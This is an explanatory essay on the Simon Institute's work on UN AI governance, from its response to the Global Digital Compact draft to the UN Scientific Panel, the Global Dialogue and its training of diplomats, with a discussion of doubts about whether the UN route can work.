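The first version of the Global Digital Compact, the zero draft, came out in the spring of 2024. Its opening paragraphs, reproduced with a commentary in Teleanu's *Global Digital Compact*, warned of "the misuse and missed use of digital technologies". The institute wrote a seven-page response, which Sebastian Schmidt summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI* (2024). The institute praised the draft for going beyond vague principles. The draft proposed creating four new entities or mechanisms and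 strengthening existing ones to avoid overlap.

According to Schmidt, the institute found four gaps. The draft treated AI as a single technology. The institute wanted governments to distinguish advanced AI from narrow AI, which developers build for a particular task such as reading medical scans. Governments could then put safety rules on advanced systems and still spread the benefits of AI widely. The institute also asked them to agree on red lines, meaning thresholds beyond which a risk would be unacceptable. The summary gives no example of a threshold, though the choice matters. The computing power used in training, for instance, is fairly easy to measure but is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

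The institute's other two requests were more political. It wanted the Compact to acknowledge how much the Global South contributes to the AI supply chain, which depends on mined minerals and on workers who label training data. It also pointed out that the draft did not settle where and how countries would make decisions about AI.

Member states adopted the Compact in September 2024. The NYU Center on International Cooperation (2025) counted 70 commitments in it, on subjects from connecting schools and hospitals to disinformation. In an interview published in March 2026 (Xiao, 2026, *Global Perspectives丨Interview with Maxime Stauffer*), Stauffer named three steps forward in the part on AI: a scientific panel on AI, a global dialogue on AI governance, and work towards a fund that could help pay for AI infrastructure in poorer countries. He probably gave the interview in 2025, since he dated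 the Compact to "last year".

These steps meet only a small part of the institute's requests. The Compact set no red lines, and its commitments cover AI in general, without separate rules for advanced systems. It offered developing countries help with using AI, whereas the institute had asked for recognition of their role in making it. The dialogue comes closest to giving countries a place to make decisions. Stauffer called it a forum for negotiating universal norms, but its mandate, as quoted in CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, makes it only a platform "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned".

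The institute was one of hundreds of contributors to the Compact, alongside China and Microsoft. The UN's advisory body on AI had also recommended both the panel and the dialogue. No available evidence links any clause of the final text to the institute.

### A design for scientific assessments

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), a paper about what a scientific panel should do, appeared a month before the Compact's adoption. Seifert and Stauffer were among its 24 authors. It drew on a workshop that Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, had held in July. The paper includes a caveat that not every author agreed with every point, so it is not a statement of the institute's position.

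Governments find it hard to act together on AI if they disagree about the facts. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Britain, 28 countries and the European Union started a report on the risks of advanced AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024. Pouget and colleagues thought it the most important step so far towards a shared understanding, but saw several limits. It covered only the risks of general-purpose AI, and Ireland's representative objected that its tone was "excessively negative". Most of the countries involved were rich. The report also relied on published sources, although companies keep much of the latest data private.

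Fixing one of these problems tends to make another worse. If more countries take part, the findings gain political weight but take longer to agree. A wider scope attracts countries that care more about economic benefits than about extreme risks, but leaves less room for technical depth. Requiring peer review makes the evidence more reliable but less current. Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single institution could do everything and proposed two reports.

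The UN would produce the broader report, covering benefits as well as risks over a cycle of several years. Scientists and governments would write it together, as they do at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where representatives of 195 countries approve the summary line by line. The IPCC process usually takes five to seven years and can weaken the findings, but governments that have argued over a text are more likely to accept it. Pouget and colleagues preferred this model to that of the UN's committee on atomic radiation, where governments review drafts without approving them, because radiation science is fairly stable and only 31 countries sit on that committee.

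The second report would cover only the risks of advanced AI, and a different organisation would publish it at least once a year. Independent academics would have editorial control, and governments would do little more than endorse the list of questions. The paper compared three possible hosts. The national AI safety institutes had the technical knowledge, but most countries did not have one. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, had long experience of yearly expert reports but was unlikely to bring in China as an equal partner. The International Science Council was more inclusive but had less dependable funding. The two reports could share advisers and hold joint events, as long as neither delayed the other.

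Stauffer also contributed to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025), a memo that proposed a similar division of labour. The summits begun at Bletchley Park would have two tracks, one for leading AI countries and companies to discuss the governance of advanced AI, and one for a larger group of countries to discuss AI in the public interest. The memo had 30 authors and the same kind of disclaimer. It recommended regular contact with the UN but kept the central work on advanced AI outside it, because no forum other than the summits was dedicated to the most capable systems.

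### The Panel and the Dialogue

The Compact left the design of the two new bodies open, and their design became the institute's main concern in 2025. According to a Luma notice for its visit to the San Francisco Bay Area, the institute's priority until September 2025 was a scientific panel that could "rapidly build consensus on emerging capabilities and risks" and had the support of both the United States and China. Digital Watch reports that the institute made recommendations for the Panel and the Dialogue throughout the year, wrote a report on how to structure them and held workshops to support the negotiations.

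The institute was also exploring mediation between the United States and China. According to the Luma notice, a shortage of diplomats, especially American ones, was causing misunderstandings among both rivals and allies, and the institute could help because it was independent and had contacts with governments. The notice also said that the West needed to "keep authoritarian AI capabilities in check", partly through export controls. That was a way to interest an American audience in diplomacy, but it is hard to reconcile with the neutrality for which the notice praised the institute, and it would have given a Chinese diplomat who read it reason to doubt that the institute was impartial.

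On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) reports that member states formally launched both in September. The Panel has 40 members from every region. According to the United Nations, they serve in a personal capacity, independent of governments and companies.

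The Panel differs considerably from the UN process that Pouget and colleagues had recommended, in which governments would help write the report. They had warned that a purely scientist-led UN process could dilute the content on AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The overall arrangement is closer to their proposal, because the report begun at Bletchley Park also continued. Bengio, who led that report, became a co-chair of the UN Panel, so the two processes share expertise in the way the paper had suggested.

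It is harder to say whether the institute achieved its own aim. The Panel has American and Chinese members, but they don't represent their governments, so their presence doesn't show that either government supports the Panel. No source credits the institute with any provision of the resolution.

### Training diplomats

The institute tries to reduce the disadvantage that negotiators with no AI experience face against those backed by expert ministries by training diplomats. This training is the part of its current work most like what the founders planned in 2021. Digital Watch lists a three-part series of briefings on AI governance for permanent missions (countries' embassies to the UN) in Geneva, and courses in English and French for missions in New York. Diplomats also watched live demonstrations of what AI systems could do. A demonstration can correct an outdated impression of AI faster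 than a lecture, though a well-chosen example may make a system look more reliable than it is.

Some sessions dealt with a single policy question, such as compute governance or benefit-sharing. Compute governance means using control over chips and data centres to influence who can build advanced AI. Chips are physical objects that governments can count and track, unlike software, which people can copy. Benefit-sharing means spreading the gains from AI to countries that do not develop it. The two can conflict, since restrictions on chips may also hold back countries that want to build their own AI industry.

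Other workshops helped diplomats prepare for negotiations on the Panel and the Dialogue, and the institute gives individual briefings on request. Digital Watch lists these activities but gives no attendance figures or evidence of what participants did differently afterwards. Sempere's 2022 complaint that he couldn't tell what the institute had added therefore applies to the AI training too.

### What changed and what stayed

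| | 2021–2022 | 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Global catastrophic risks and the interests of future generations | Frontier AI |
| Role | Training officials and connecting them with researchers | The same, plus recommendations on UN texts and institutions |
| Research | How long-term policymaking works | How to design international institutions for AI |
| Audience | Diplomats, UN officials and longtermist researchers, mainly in Geneva | Diplomats and officials in Geneva and New York, AI researchers and companies |

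The institute initially chose not to specialise, make its own recommendations or build up in-house research, but it later reversed these choices. By 2025 it was doing in-depth research on AI institutions, although its publicly recorded large grants total roughly $3 million, well below the amount it had once set as a condition for such research.

The institute's method changed much less than its focus. It still works from Geneva, concentrates on the UN and acts as an intermediary between experts and officials. It also still works largely in private, which may let diplomats speak more freely. In *Communications Lead*, a job advert online in January 2026, the institute says that much of the work "happens behind closed doors".

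Work on other risks faded. Digital Watch's profile of the institute places disaster risk reduction in its "early years" and lists no biosecurity project after the change of focus. The profile now describes *Hazards with Escalation Potential* as explaining how AI may soon become a main driver of various hazards, although AI was only one part of the report. The institute still offers its framework for future-proofing institutions and mentions biotechnology and quantum computing among the technologies that need foresight. At the summit in September 2024, governments adopted the Compact and a Declaration on Future Generations. The profile mentions only the Compact, although the declaration was close to the institute's founding purpose.

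The institute's descriptions of itself changed more slowly than its work. A job advert online in April 2024, months after the institute had narrowed its focus, still described it as supporting "the governance of emerging technologies and existential risks". The Effective Altruism Forum entry on the institute named only catastrophic risks in 2022, but by November 2025 it referred to international cooperation on "governing frontier AI". The adverts of 2026 describe the institute as working between frontier AI governance and international diplomacy.

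Giving What We Can still had the broader wording online in April 2025, and Every.org still had it in February 2026. Other organisations may leave old text online for years, and the institute may choose different words for donors, diplomats and job applicants.

### The first Global Dialogue

The Panel first met in New York on 3 March 2026. The UN held the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reported more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants.

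Governments at the meeting discussed the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026), which sets out where scientists agree and disagree about AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks. According to a summary by the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing (I-AIIG, 2026), the report's main conclusion was that AI is advancing faster than the world can measure or govern it. Bengio told UN News (2026) much the same before the meeting, adding that AI was approaching or surpassing human abilities in many domains.

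On the first day the Simon Institute and I-AIIG hosted an official side event on scientific cooperation, with nearly 200 participants and more than a dozen partner organisations. Xue Lan, the dean of I-AIIG, argued that excluding scientists over their nationality harms everyone's interests, and proposed "safe zones" for joint work in areas such as AI safety. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wanted internationally agreed limits on how AI systems may behave, similar to the red lines the institute had requested two years earlier. Maria Ressa, the Panel's other co-chair, and Song Haitao, a member, also took part.

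The event shows that the institute could bring together members of the Panel and work openly with a leading Chinese university. The speakers I-AIIG named included a Chinese ambassador and Kenya's technology envoy, but no American official. The event is therefore better evidence of the institute's access to China than of its ability to connect China and the United States.

Renata Dwan spoke for the institute as its director of tech diplomacy. She had previously advised the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy and led that office's support for drafting the Compact, according to the Doha Forum's *Dr. Renata Dwan*. She had also directed the UN's disarmament research institute. The institute had only two founders in 2022, one of them full-time, and now employed someone with direct experience of the UN process. Dwan did her work on the Compact for the UN, so it doesn't count as influence by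 the institute.

The institute planned to grow further. A July 2026 notice, *Exciting opportunities at Principles of Intelligence, the Simon Institute, and LEEP*, advertised four specialist jobs, based in Geneva or remote. The second Global Dialogue is due in 2027.

### Doubts about the UN route

Powerful countries may not want the UN to govern AI. In April 2024, while diplomats were discussing the zero draft, *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024) reported on a confidential American paper that questioned the need for new UN institutions on AI. The Panel and the Dialogue went ahead despite American doubts, but binding rules would be much harder to achieve. Chatham House, a British think tank, argued that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on companies it can regulate itself, and that China cannot accept inspections giving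 outsiders access to confidential models. The title of Brookings' briefing for a July 2026 meeting, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), suggests that the summer's diplomacy had not brought the two countries closer.

Stauffer told Xiao that AI governance needs three foundations: science, safety and access. The Panel provides some of the science, and training and a possible fund could provide some of the access. For safety, he wanted a global regime to verify that developers follow safety protocols, because no reliable system existed and he saw a real risk of losing control of AI. This is a serious problem for his programme, because nothing the UN created in 2025 can do such verification, and Chatham House thought the two leading AI powers would refuse it.

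The new bodies can assess evidence and hold discussions, but by design they can't order a company to stop training a model. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) called them "mostly powerless" but argued that they could set important agendas if governments used them well. On the day the Dialogue opened, Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, called it a chance to start building a global agency for AI. They considered the technology too important to leave to a few companies or powerful states. An agency would still need those states' consent, unless it oversaw only countries that use AI but don't build it.

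The Panel's modest role depends on trust. Oweke wrote in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the Panel could give governments a common basis of evidence only if it balanced independence, expertise and political legitimacy. Governments can more easily dismiss a report they did not help write, as Pouget and colleagues had feared.

The UN is also slow compared with AI development. Twenty-two months passed between the adoption of the Compact and the first Dialogue, and the Panel's first report was only preliminary. This pace is quick by IPCC standards, but a new generation of AI models can appear within months.

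Stauffer said that only about 2 per cent of the UN's publications concerned science and technology, and that most member states had no tradition of governing advanced technology. He worried that AI was shifting the balance of power in ways nobody had experience of managing, which made it easier for countries to misread each other's intentions. Countries also increasingly reserved dialogue for those who already agreed, he said. He found discussions of helping developing countries shallow because they rarely separated what AI specifically required from ordinary internet infrastructure or estimated the cost. One of his remedies was to let governments count spending on digital technology as official development aid.

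Stauffer's case for the UN rested mainly on legitimacy. He argued that the British-led summits, the G7 and the OECD are largely controlled by rich countries and cannot create a system that everyone accepts. Most developing countries will depend on AI models built elsewhere, so they have a strong interest in a forum where they have a seat. This is a good argument for including them, but it doesn't show that the UN can restrain the countries that build the models. His example of dialogue worth continuing despite limited results was the 2024 Geneva talks on AI, which the American and Chinese governments held directly with each other.
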